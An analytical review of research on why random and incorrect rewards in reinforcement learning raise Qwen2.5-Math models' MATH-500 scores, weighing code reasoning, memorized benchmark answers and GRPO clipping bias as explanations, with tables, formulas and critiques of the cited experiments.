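To find out what was different about Qwen, Shao and colleagues read the answers the models gave before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, along with the code's supposed output, in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. They call this habit code reasoning.

In one problem, the model had to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, followed by the output 10.816653826391969, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. The decimal is correct to 14 places, even though the model only predicted it as text.

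Shao and colleagues counted an answer as code reasoning if it contained the word "python", and compared accuracy with and without it:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama models, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | – | – |

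(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, their own table gives 35.0%, but their introduction gives 28.0%, and only the lower figure is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. The 35.0 is probably a slip, since it is also the percentage of answers without code.)

The two Qwen2.5-Math models are far more accurate when they write code. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B SFT write code nearly all the time and are less accurate when they do. This second result is less certain than the percentages suggest, because Qwen2.5-7B answered only 39 problems without code and OLMo 2 7B SFT answered only ten, of which it got four right. The models also weren't told when to write code, and they may have used prose mostly on easier problems.

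Models in the same family don't always share the habit of writing code. OLMo 2 7B never writes code on this test, but its instruction-tuned version does so in 98% of answers, so instruction tuning must have introduced the habit. Qwen2.5-7B writes code constantly while Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't, although Shao and colleagues describe the two as having the same pretraining data.

### How much of the gain comes from switching to code

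Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to write code more often during training. With the majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards, the proportion of answers containing code rose to around 90% within the first 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. With rewards based on correct labels, it also rose quickly at first, but then fell as the model's prose solutions improved.

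Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups, according to whether the model used code or prose before training and which of the two it used afterwards. They then calculated how much of the overall improvement came from each group. For a group *d* within the whole test *D*, the partial contribution score is

$$C_d=\frac{\sum_{x\in d}\big(\mathbb{I}[x_t\ \text{correct}]-\mathbb{I}[x_0\ \text{correct}]\big)}{\sum_{x\in D}\big(\mathbb{I}[x_t\ \text{correct}]-\mathbb{I}[x_0\ \text{correct}]\big)}$$

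where $x_0$ is the model's answer to problem *x* before training, $x_t$ is its answer afterwards, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is thus the group's net increase in correct answers divided by the net increase for the whole test.

With the format reward, for example, the model went from 247 correct answers to 357 after 150 steps, a net increase of 110. On the 152 problems where it switched from prose to code, it went from 36 correct answers to 119, an increase of 83. The score for that group is 83/110, or about 75%.

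Averaged over the five rewards, the problems that switched from prose to code account for 58.3% of the gain. The average hides a wide spread, which can be worked out from the same counts:

| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers with code | Share of gain from prose-to-code problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
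| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

The less a reward has to do with correctness, the larger the share of the gain that comes from switching to code. With random rewards, the model switched to code on 142 problems, and its correct answers on them rose from 34 to 98. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, its correct answers fell from 164 to 155. Random rewards mostly brought out the model's existing habit of using code, and there is no sign that they made it better at solving problems that way.

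Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from problems that the model solved in prose at the end of training, including many that it had first attempted in code. The random reward raised the score by 21.4 points, about three-quarters as much, but the answers suggest that the two rewards changed the model in rather different ways, which the scores alone would not show.

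The score counts all the improvement on a group's problems towards that group, whatever the cause. If training also taught the model to stop rambling, for example, the benefit on the switched problems would count towards the switch. Prose answers improved as well, which is some reason to suspect this. With random rewards, the model kept answering 33 problems in prose, and its correct answers on them rose from 15 to 31. That group is small and perhaps unusually easy, but something other than code must have helped there.

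In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the switch to code accounts for 78.7% of an average gain of 28.5 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of an average gain of 30.6 points comes from problems on which the model switched from code to prose. These averages cover only the rewards that changed the model's strategy. Both models moved towards the approach that worked better for them, and the Qwen2.5-7B result shows that code is not inherently better than prose.

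### Forcing and rewarding code

All of this is correlation, so Shao and colleagues also changed the amount of code directly. In the simplest test, they did no training and just made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy on MATH-500 changed as follows:

| Model | Change (points) | Ordinary prompt | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
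| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

One sentence gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a gain of 15.0 points, compared with 21.4 from 300 training steps with random rewards. The result also suggests that the problems the model had been solving in prose were probably no harder for it, so difficulty probably doesn't explain its lower accuracy in prose in the earlier comparison. If those problems had been harder, forcing the model to use code on everything should have brought its accuracy below the 60.9% it had when it chose code freely, but its accuracy was 64.4%.

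The losses are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers, so the forced opening can't have increased its use of code by much, but its accuracy almost halved. The opening must have done other damage, perhaps by leading the model to write a different kind of program or to give its answer in a form the checker couldn't read. The same may be true of Llama. Its drop of 21.6 points shows that the prompt is bad for Llama, but not how much of the drop is due to code.

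Shao and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening. The other models improved little. Some of them had little chance to improve, because a model that never writes "python" never receives the reward. Their results therefore aren't separate evidence that code wouldn't have helped them.

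### Forbidding code

The opposite test rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains came entirely from code, they should have disappeared.

When the model had to avoid code, it stopped improving with the format reward. With incorrect labels, it still gained as much on MATH-500 as before, but less on AMC and AIME. It also continued to improve with correct answers.

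The format result is weaker evidence than it looks, because forbidding code removes the model's best method as well as one source of improvement. Tidier answers could have produced a gain that the loss of code cancelled out. The incorrect-label result is harder to explain away. A model whose prose answers had been only 28% accurate reached the same MATH-500 score without code as with it. Code reasoning therefore can't be necessary for that gain, even if it is the easiest way to achieve it when code is allowed.

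Two of the other models did better when code was forbidden. OLMo 2 7B SFT got worse with the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when the ban on code was added. Qwen2.5-7B often did better with the ban too. Both models are more accurate in prose, so the ban happened to push them towards their better method. An OLMo 2 model can therefore improve with a reward that doesn't favor correct answers, as long as the reward favors something that correlates with correctness in that model.

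Shao and colleagues report this test for correct, format and incorrect-label rewards, but not for random ones. The omission makes sense because a random reward combined with a ban on code would favor prose answers on average, so it would no longer be random. But the best evidence linking code to the random-reward gain is therefore still the counts of switched problems and the forced opening, and neither shows that the gain would disappear without code.

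Wu and colleagues gained 16.7 points from random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to explain if random rewards merely strengthen a model's most common habit. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this model already wrote code almost all the time and did worse when it used code, so strengthening that habit shouldn't have helped. Wu and colleagues used a different algorithm and may have used prompts that led to less code, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it does suggest that some other habit was involved.

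### Repetition and mislabeled answers

One candidate is repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat the same text at the end of a response, sometimes without giving a final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports this on MATH-500 in up to about 40% of responses from the 1.5B model and 20% from the 7B model, compared with about 2% from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

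Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoid this problem. They tried a reward that gives 0 to a response if any string appears in it more than ten times, and 1 otherwise. It raised both Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models' scores stayed about the same or fell. Some of the apparent benefit of code may therefore come from programs with an output leading to a definite end. Less repetition would also help explain why prose answers improved. Llama has little to gain because it seldom repeats itself.

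Some of the labels used for the incorrect-label result were in fact correct. Shao and colleagues mention in their slides that a few were variants of the right answer that the software had failed to recognize. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that eight of 20 randomly sampled labels were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. They reviewed the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it.

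When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and no higher than one trained with the format reward. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points, and a large advantage over the format reward. Although Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times as high, supposedly wrong labels that were actually right probably account for part of the original 24.1 points. They might also explain some of the gain that remained when code was banned, because a correct label rewards good reasoning in prose as much as in Python.

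Zhu and Kang go further and call the earlier findings invalid. This is a fair criticism of the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as right ones, but it leaves the main puzzle unsolved, because the model trained on truly wrong labels still beat the base model with a single attempt per problem. With several attempts, it fell behind the base model by up to 6.1 points, as one would expect if training had made the model favor certain answers without widening the range of problems it could solve.

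They also tried labels chosen at random, such as an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This experiment differs from giving rewards at random, so the drop is not a failure to reproduce the random-reward result. A random label consistently rewards one particular answer, which is almost always wrong, while a random reward is equally likely to go to a right or a wrong answer.

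Code reasoning is therefore a good explanation of part of the Qwen2.5-Math result. Shao and colleagues present it as a case study rather than a complete account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the competing studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Where the habit may come from

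Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on altered versions of benchmark questions. The model kept writing code and answering correctly when they changed only the numbers, but it stopped using code when they put the same mathematics in a different story. A general preference for programming should have persisted when the story changed, so the habit seems to depend partly on the typical wording of benchmark questions.

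In the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of the paper's co-authors suggests that Alibaba may have caused the habit by using synthetic problems that kept the text of benchmark questions but changed the numbers, with solutions produced using software tools. The post also compares how precisely models can predict a program's numerical output without running it. On one MATH question, OpenAI's o3 was right to about eight decimal places, while OLMo 32B went wrong at the fourth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's long, accurate decimals are remarkable for a model of its size. Practice on many similar calculations would explain them, but so would having seen some of the results before.

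## Memorized benchmark answers as a rival explanation

Memorization could also explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from random rewards. If its training data included the MATH-500 problems and their solutions, reinforcement learning could simply have made the model reproduce memorized answers.

A group based at Fudan University makes this case in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Their argument has three premises:

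1. Qwen2.5's training data contained the older benchmarks, including MATH-500.
2. Spurious rewards make the model retrieve the answers it memorized from them.
3. On problems that can't have leaked, the gains disappear.

They consider one alternative to contamination, that Qwen is simply better at mathematics than Llama. They argue that if this were the reason, spurious rewards should also help Qwen on new problems. Another possibility is that Qwen has a particular method, such as writing code, that it uses only on certain kinds of problem. Random rewards could then fail on a new test because the test doesn't prompt the model to use that method.

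### Completing a question from its opening

To check for leakage, the group cut off each benchmark question partway through and had the model continue it, always choosing the most likely next token. A model that produces the missing part word for word has very probably seen the question before.

One MATH-500 problem is about the number of ways to write 2²⁴ as a perfect power. The group gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, which don't mention 2²⁴ or powers. The model completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued the same words with a different question, about divisors, and added multiple-choice options.

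The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the question's text. MinervaMath is a set of 272 problems from 2022.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
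| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Skill at guessing how mathematics problems end can't explain these results, since it would have helped on the newer tests too. (A few short endings can be guessed, and both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions when shown 80% of the text.) So either Alibaba's filter missed much of MATH, or the problems were in the general text that Qwen2.5 was trained on earlier.

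Qwen3 shows the same signs. Given the first 60% of each question, the 4B, 8B and 14B base models completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly. The post-trained 8B model completed only 5.8%, so an audit of a finished chat model could easily miss contamination in its base model.

### Remembering the question or the answer

Completing a question exactly is good evidence that the model saw the question. It is weaker evidence that the model memorized the answer, because it might recall the question and then solve it in the usual way. The group therefore also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

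| Test | Whole question | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 53.0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

(The model does better on whole MATH-500 questions here than in Shao and colleagues' tests because the group left out the chat template.)

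The MATH-500 figures are weaker evidence of memorized answers than they look. If the model recalled 54.6% of the questions exactly and solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get 39.4% of all the problems right without having memorized any answers. That is about three-quarters of the 53.6% it actually got right, and questions it recalled almost exactly could account for some of the rest.

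The AIME results are harder to explain this way. On the 2025 exam, the model solved five of the 30 problems when it saw the whole text, one when it saw the first 80%, and none when it saw less, as expected of a model that needs the question. On the 2024 exam, it solved four problems when it saw the whole text and also four when it saw only 40%. From that 40%, it completed only five of the 30 questions exactly, and a model that normally solves 13% of such problems wouldn't be expected to get four right out of so few. It had probably memorized the answers or whole solutions, although the numbers are very small.

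Llama 3.1 8B got 2.4% of the MATH-500 answers right from 60% of the question, but it got only 1.6% right from the whole question, so its instruction-tuned version is a better comparison. That version's score fell from 43.6% with the whole question to 7.4% with 40% of it, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept more than half of its score.

Some of Qwen's continuations also contained full worked solutions, including valid Python that was never executed. The group suspects that the training data included public pages that paired problems with detailed solutions. If so, Qwen may have learned to write code from some of the same pages that contained the answers.

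### Random rewards on new arithmetic

The group then built a test that Qwen could not have memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* calls it RandomCalculation. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions with between 1 and 20 arithmetic steps. There are 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

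and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model would almost never match such an answer to the last digit, so an all-or-nothing reward would give it hardly anything to learn from. The group used a continuous reward for the correct-answer condition instead. If the model's answer is *a* and the right answer is *b*, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

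where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the error relative to the size of the answer.

In the example above, an answer of 8590 earns about 0.5, because it is off by more than 1 but very close in relative terms. An answer of 0 earns nothing. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, even though a model could reach it by adding the two squares and ignoring everything in between. A high score on this test can therefore mean something different from a high score on MATH-500.

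The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems, and separately on 700 ten-step problems, and tested it on the other 300 of each. With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually passed the best reward among 16 responses from the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, which is high when the answer is bad, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct didn't pass its own best-of-16 mark even with the correct reward.

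They conclude that these results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation and point to contamination. That conclusion is too strong, partly because they also mention small, unstable gains from spurious rewards on the five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format.

A larger problem is that RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in much more than leakage. It contains bare arithmetic expressions and an instruction to evaluate them step by step. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stopped writing code when they put familiar mathematics into an unfamiliar story, so it may not write much code here either. Even if it did, it would have to predict long decimals after several operations without running the code. Random rewards could fail on this test because Qwen's usual method of writing code is unavailable or doesn't work well.

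The training problems changed too, from DeepScaleR's mixed collection to the arithmetic itself, and the group scored answers by closeness instead of exact correctness. The continuous reward doesn't affect the random rewards, but it makes the comparison with MATH-500 less direct. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen on every mathematical task, but it can't establish whether they work on MATH-500 because of memorized answers.

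AIME 2025 is a closer comparison in style. Spurious rewards produce weak results there, but a strategy that depends on familiar wording would explain those results about as well as contamination would.

### Looking for retrieval inside the model

The group's evidence that spurious rewards trigger retrieval is indirect. They compared Qwen's responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. After random-reward training, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take the higher overlap as a sign that the model was reciting memorized material on MATH-500. However, training with the correct reward left nearly as much overlap on MATH-500 (0.56), and RandomCalculation responses would probably share less wording anyway because they are full of long decimals.

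In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence and asked why a model that had memorized the answers would get so many problems wrong before training. They hypothesize that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stored the answers but often failed to use them, and that training with spurious rewards made it rely on them more.

They first measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a given text. For an answer of *T* tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ following a prompt *X*, it is

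$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability.

Yan and colleagues tracked Qwen over 150 steps of training with the incorrect-label reward. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text, meaning that Qwen became more confident of the answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo 2, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high for the answers too, which counts against the idea that it had merely learned what an answer usually looks like. But LiveMathBench is also much harder for Qwen, so the model may have had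 little idea of those answers, either from memory or by solving the problems.

They then tried to find where in the model the change happens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text through 28 layers, each passing a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. In activation patching, a researcher runs one model on a prompt, replaces its activations at a chosen layer with another model's, and checks how the output changes. If copying a trained model's activations into the untrained model makes it answer correctly, those activations contribute to the answer.

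Yan and colleagues copied activations from the model trained with spurious rewards into the base model. Copying from the feed-forward part of a layer, which researchers often regard as a store of facts, recovered far more correct answers than copying from the attention part, which moves information between tokens. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that the model starts to retrieve an answer in layers 18 to 20. They found no similar pattern in Llama or OLMo 2.

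To test this, they restored the base model's feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, but stayed at 70% on the corresponding LiveMathBench problems. They also strengthened or weakened the activity of ten selected neurons in a layer. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. These changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

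The neuron result is fairly weak. Yan and colleagues chose the neurons partly because they promote the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them would be expected to help. Accuracies in their full results move in steps of 2.5 points, so the sample was probably about 40 problems. Some layers outside the proposed circuit also show larger changes in accuracy.

Yan and colleagues' method of identifying leaked problems is a bigger concern. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But in Shao and colleagues' random-reward run, most of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from prose to code. By this definition, every newly solved problem of that kind would count as leaked, whether or not the model had seen the answer. The label has some support, since the model also became better at completing these questions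 from fragments after training. However, the base model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems when Yan and colleagues ran it for the reset experiment, even though they had selected those problems because it got them wrong. Different prompts or sampling may explain this, but the base model could evidently already solve many of the problems.

MinervaMath is another difficulty because the evidence that it is contaminated conflicts. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because its scores changed so much after spurious training, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the Fudan group's audit. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on MinervaMath's leaked problems by 16 points, a larger drop than on MATH-500. Either the completion test misses some kinds of contamination, such as reworded questions with the same answers, or these layers do more than retrieve memorized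 answers.

A later experiment weakened the circuit only when a classifier reading layer 19 flagged a problem as likely leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and the model got 19 of those 79 wrong again. It flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is better evidence that some of the gains depend on memorization, but it directly accounts for only about 15% of the newly solved problems. The true share could be higher, because the intervention only halved the activity of the selected neurons.

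The results for Qwen3-8B are mixed. The model completes leaked questions in a similar way, and its feed-forward layers change in a similar pattern, with a peak at layer 33. But patching didn't produce the distinctive result at the middle layers, and Qwen3-8B's recovery looked more like Llama's. Yan and colleagues conclude that spurious training activates memorized answers less strongly in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

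### Gains where no answers leaked

Wu and colleagues ran the same completion test on KOR-Bench's Operation puzzles, on which Llama had gained from random rewards. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B completed a single puzzle exactly, even when shown 80% of the text. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on these puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%.

Learning the answer format might explain part of that increase, but rewarding format alone added only 10.0 points, while random rewards added 26.4 and correct rewards added 55.2. The completion test could have missed reworded puzzles, but there is no sign of leakage here, and the gain is larger than the same model's gain on MATH-500.

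Results from other models suggest the same. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes helped OLMo 2 checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports gains in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Even Yan and colleagues found a small improvement on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, and they suggest that it had learned a better format or begun to use abilities it already had.

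Contamination therefore can't be the only way random rewards improve a model. It could still explain an important part of the improvement on MATH-500, because the mechanism may differ between tests.

### A memorized answer and a learned method

The prior that a model brings to reinforcement learning includes both memorized answers and learned methods. A higher MATH-500 score doesn't show which of these the training strengthened, and only the methods carry over to new problems.

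Mao and colleagues similarly distinguish remembering an answer from learning how to answer. They would count applying a familiar procedure to a new problem as generalization, even if the model has seen many similar problems. They also point out that generating problems from a template makes it harder for the model to rely on a stored answer, though some of those problems may still have appeared in a large training corpus.

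By this standard, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has learned more than a list of answers, because it could still solve benchmark questions after Shao and colleagues changed the numbers. If Alibaba trained it on altered copies of those questions, as the Interconnects post suggests, the model could have both memorized questions and learned a method for solving close variants from the same data.

This makes it difficult to tell how much of the random-reward gain comes from memory and how much from code. On a leaked problem, the model might switch to Python because it recalls a Python solution, and the correct answer would then count as evidence for both explanations. A more direct test would measure the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 and on the same problems with new numbers. Memorized answers would help only on the originals, while a method that carries over to new numbers should produce a similar gain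 on both.

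## How a reward without information can change a model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have a habit of writing code, memorized answers, or both, but neither explains why rewards assigned at random would make it rely on them more. The best-known explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule causes this. Researchers who tested this explanation got conflicting results.

### Why random rewards should do nothing

Random rewards don't push a model in any direction on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so the advantages in a group of sixteen rollouts always add up to zero. When a coin toss decides each reward, every rollout has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero.

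As Shao and colleagues point out, a fair coin penalizes correct answers as often as it rewards them, so random rewards don't help just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, the coin will on average reward six of the correct ones and penalize the other six. The same problem affects the explanation suggested by Clay and colleagues, that likely responses come up more often and so collect more rewards by chance. Those responses also collect more penalties, and the two cancel out as long as the algorithm subtracts the mean.

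An average of zero still allows each individual update to move the model. Every batch of coin tosses pushes it somewhere, and the pushes add up to a random walk. *Checking the Checkers* describes a theory that predicts this drift from a single number,

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers that don't. The theory predicts that a model improves if *J* is positive, gets worse if it is negative, and drifts if it is zero. A fair coin gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The review also reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues that fits the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and inverted the rewards on some of the questions. With 40% inverted, the model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were inverted. With 50% inverted, it learned nothing.

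Shao and colleagues' runs look less like drift. They tried five probabilities of giving a reward. Zero changed nothing, as expected, but 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points after a period of fluctuation. At 0.001, the chance that any of a prompt's 16 rollouts earns a reward is only 1.6%. In a batch of 64 prompts, only about one group affects the model's training, and the rewards in that group are random.

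If a random walk were equally likely to go up or down, all four runs would go up only one time in 16. Four runs is a small sample, but the result suggests either that the algorithm favored some behaviour that helps this model, or that the model was in a state where most changes were improvements.

### The bias that clipping introduces

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the algorithm. Clipping stops GRPO from raising a rewarded token's probability further once its probability ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and from lowering a penalized token's probability further once $\rho$ drops below $1-\epsilon$.

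With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes have the same average strength, which we can call $\mu$. Averaging over the coin tosses gives an expected gradient of

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\epsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le\rho\le 1+\epsilon\\[2pt] -\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

Within the clipping range, the upward push from rewarded rollouts and the downward push from penalized ones cancel. Above the range, only the downward push remains, so the token's probability tends to fall, and below it, only the upward push remains, so the probability tends to rise. Clipping therefore makes the expected gradient nonzero and tends to move each token back toward its old probability.

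So far this favors no token over any other. The asymmetry appears because a probability can't exceed 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the limits are:

| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The token at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, so the clipping bias pushes it up if it falls below 0.68 but never pushes it down. The tokens at 0.50 and 0.02 can reach either limit, and the one at 0.02 can rise very little before the downward push begins. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping holds back unlikely tokens and lets the model's probability concentrate on outputs that were already likely. The Interconnects post traces this idea to the developers of DAPO, who had noticed in ordinary training with correct rewards that the upper limit makes it much easier to strengthen a likely token than an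 unlikely one.

Shao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping, the average probability of the tokens in its responses rose, and it wrote code more often. Without clipping, the average probability stayed about the same. They argue that the clipping bias affects every model but raises scores only if the behaviour the model is more likely to produce also tends to give correct answers. This would explain why Llama doesn't benefit.

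The argument has two gaps. First, the upper limit is out of reach only for tokens with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Language models often assign the next token a probability that high, but not necessarily at the point where a response turns to code or to prose. A probability of 0.65, for example, has limits of 0.52 and 0.78 and can reach either.

The derivation, which covers only one token at a time, also doesn't explain why the model switched to code on most of the problems it first solved in prose. If the model was initially more likely to use prose on those problems, clipping should have made prose even more likely. Its initial tendency to use prose may have been slight, or its growing tendency to use code on other problems may have spread to these.

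### Training without clipping

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and no clipping. They did this in three ways:

- They deleted the clipping step from the code.
- They enlarged each update to use all 1,024 rollouts at once, which leaves one update per batch, so clipping never applies.
- They sampled only eight prompts at a time, which also leaves one update per batch.

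With clipping, the model gained about 21 points. None of the three alternatives matched this gain in 650 steps. In repeat runs with different random seeds, the models trained with clipping improved consistently, while those trained without it showed no meaningful improvement on average.

The average combines methods that gave different results. Runs that deleted the clipping step but kept the usual number of updates varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy without any clipping. Runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow band, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so their 650 steps contain about as many updates as 81 ordinary steps. Shao and colleagues' random rewards were slow to work even with clipping, so these runs may have been flat because they had less random movement.

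In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues varied the whole algorithm, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO and REBEL stay close to the policy gradient, the direction that would increase the expected reward. RLOO, for example, subtracts the mean of the other rewards in the group from each reward, and neither clips nor divides by a standard deviation. With correct rewards, both algorithms improved the model's accuracy. With random rewards, both left it roughly where it started, while PPO and GRPO could change it considerably in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

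They also tested GRPO on a problem with no language model, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that give the same average reward. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, produced no preference for either option. GRPO shifted the agent towards whichever option it was already more likely to choose, which is good evidence that the algorithm can strengthen an existing preference without mathematics, code or memorized answers.

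Oertell and colleagues attribute the bias to shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. Clipping is the more likely source of a consistent direction, because the advantages still add up to zero after normalization divides them by their standard deviation. Their result supports Shao and colleagues' claim that the bias exists, but not their claim about its effects. If clipping reliably strengthened a useful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO shouldn't have made the model worse on one of the seeds.

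### Whether the bias is large enough

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026) argues that clipping isn't the cause. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues, and found that the upper clipping limit affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Clipping was rare even for GRPO training, where the figure is usually below 1%.

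They then estimated how much such rare clipping could matter by splitting the objective for a rollout into a raw term, which is its value without clipping, and a correction for the tokens above the upper limit. For responses of 4,096 tokens and groups of 16, with 0.1% of tokens clipped, they calculated that the raw term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They concluded that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

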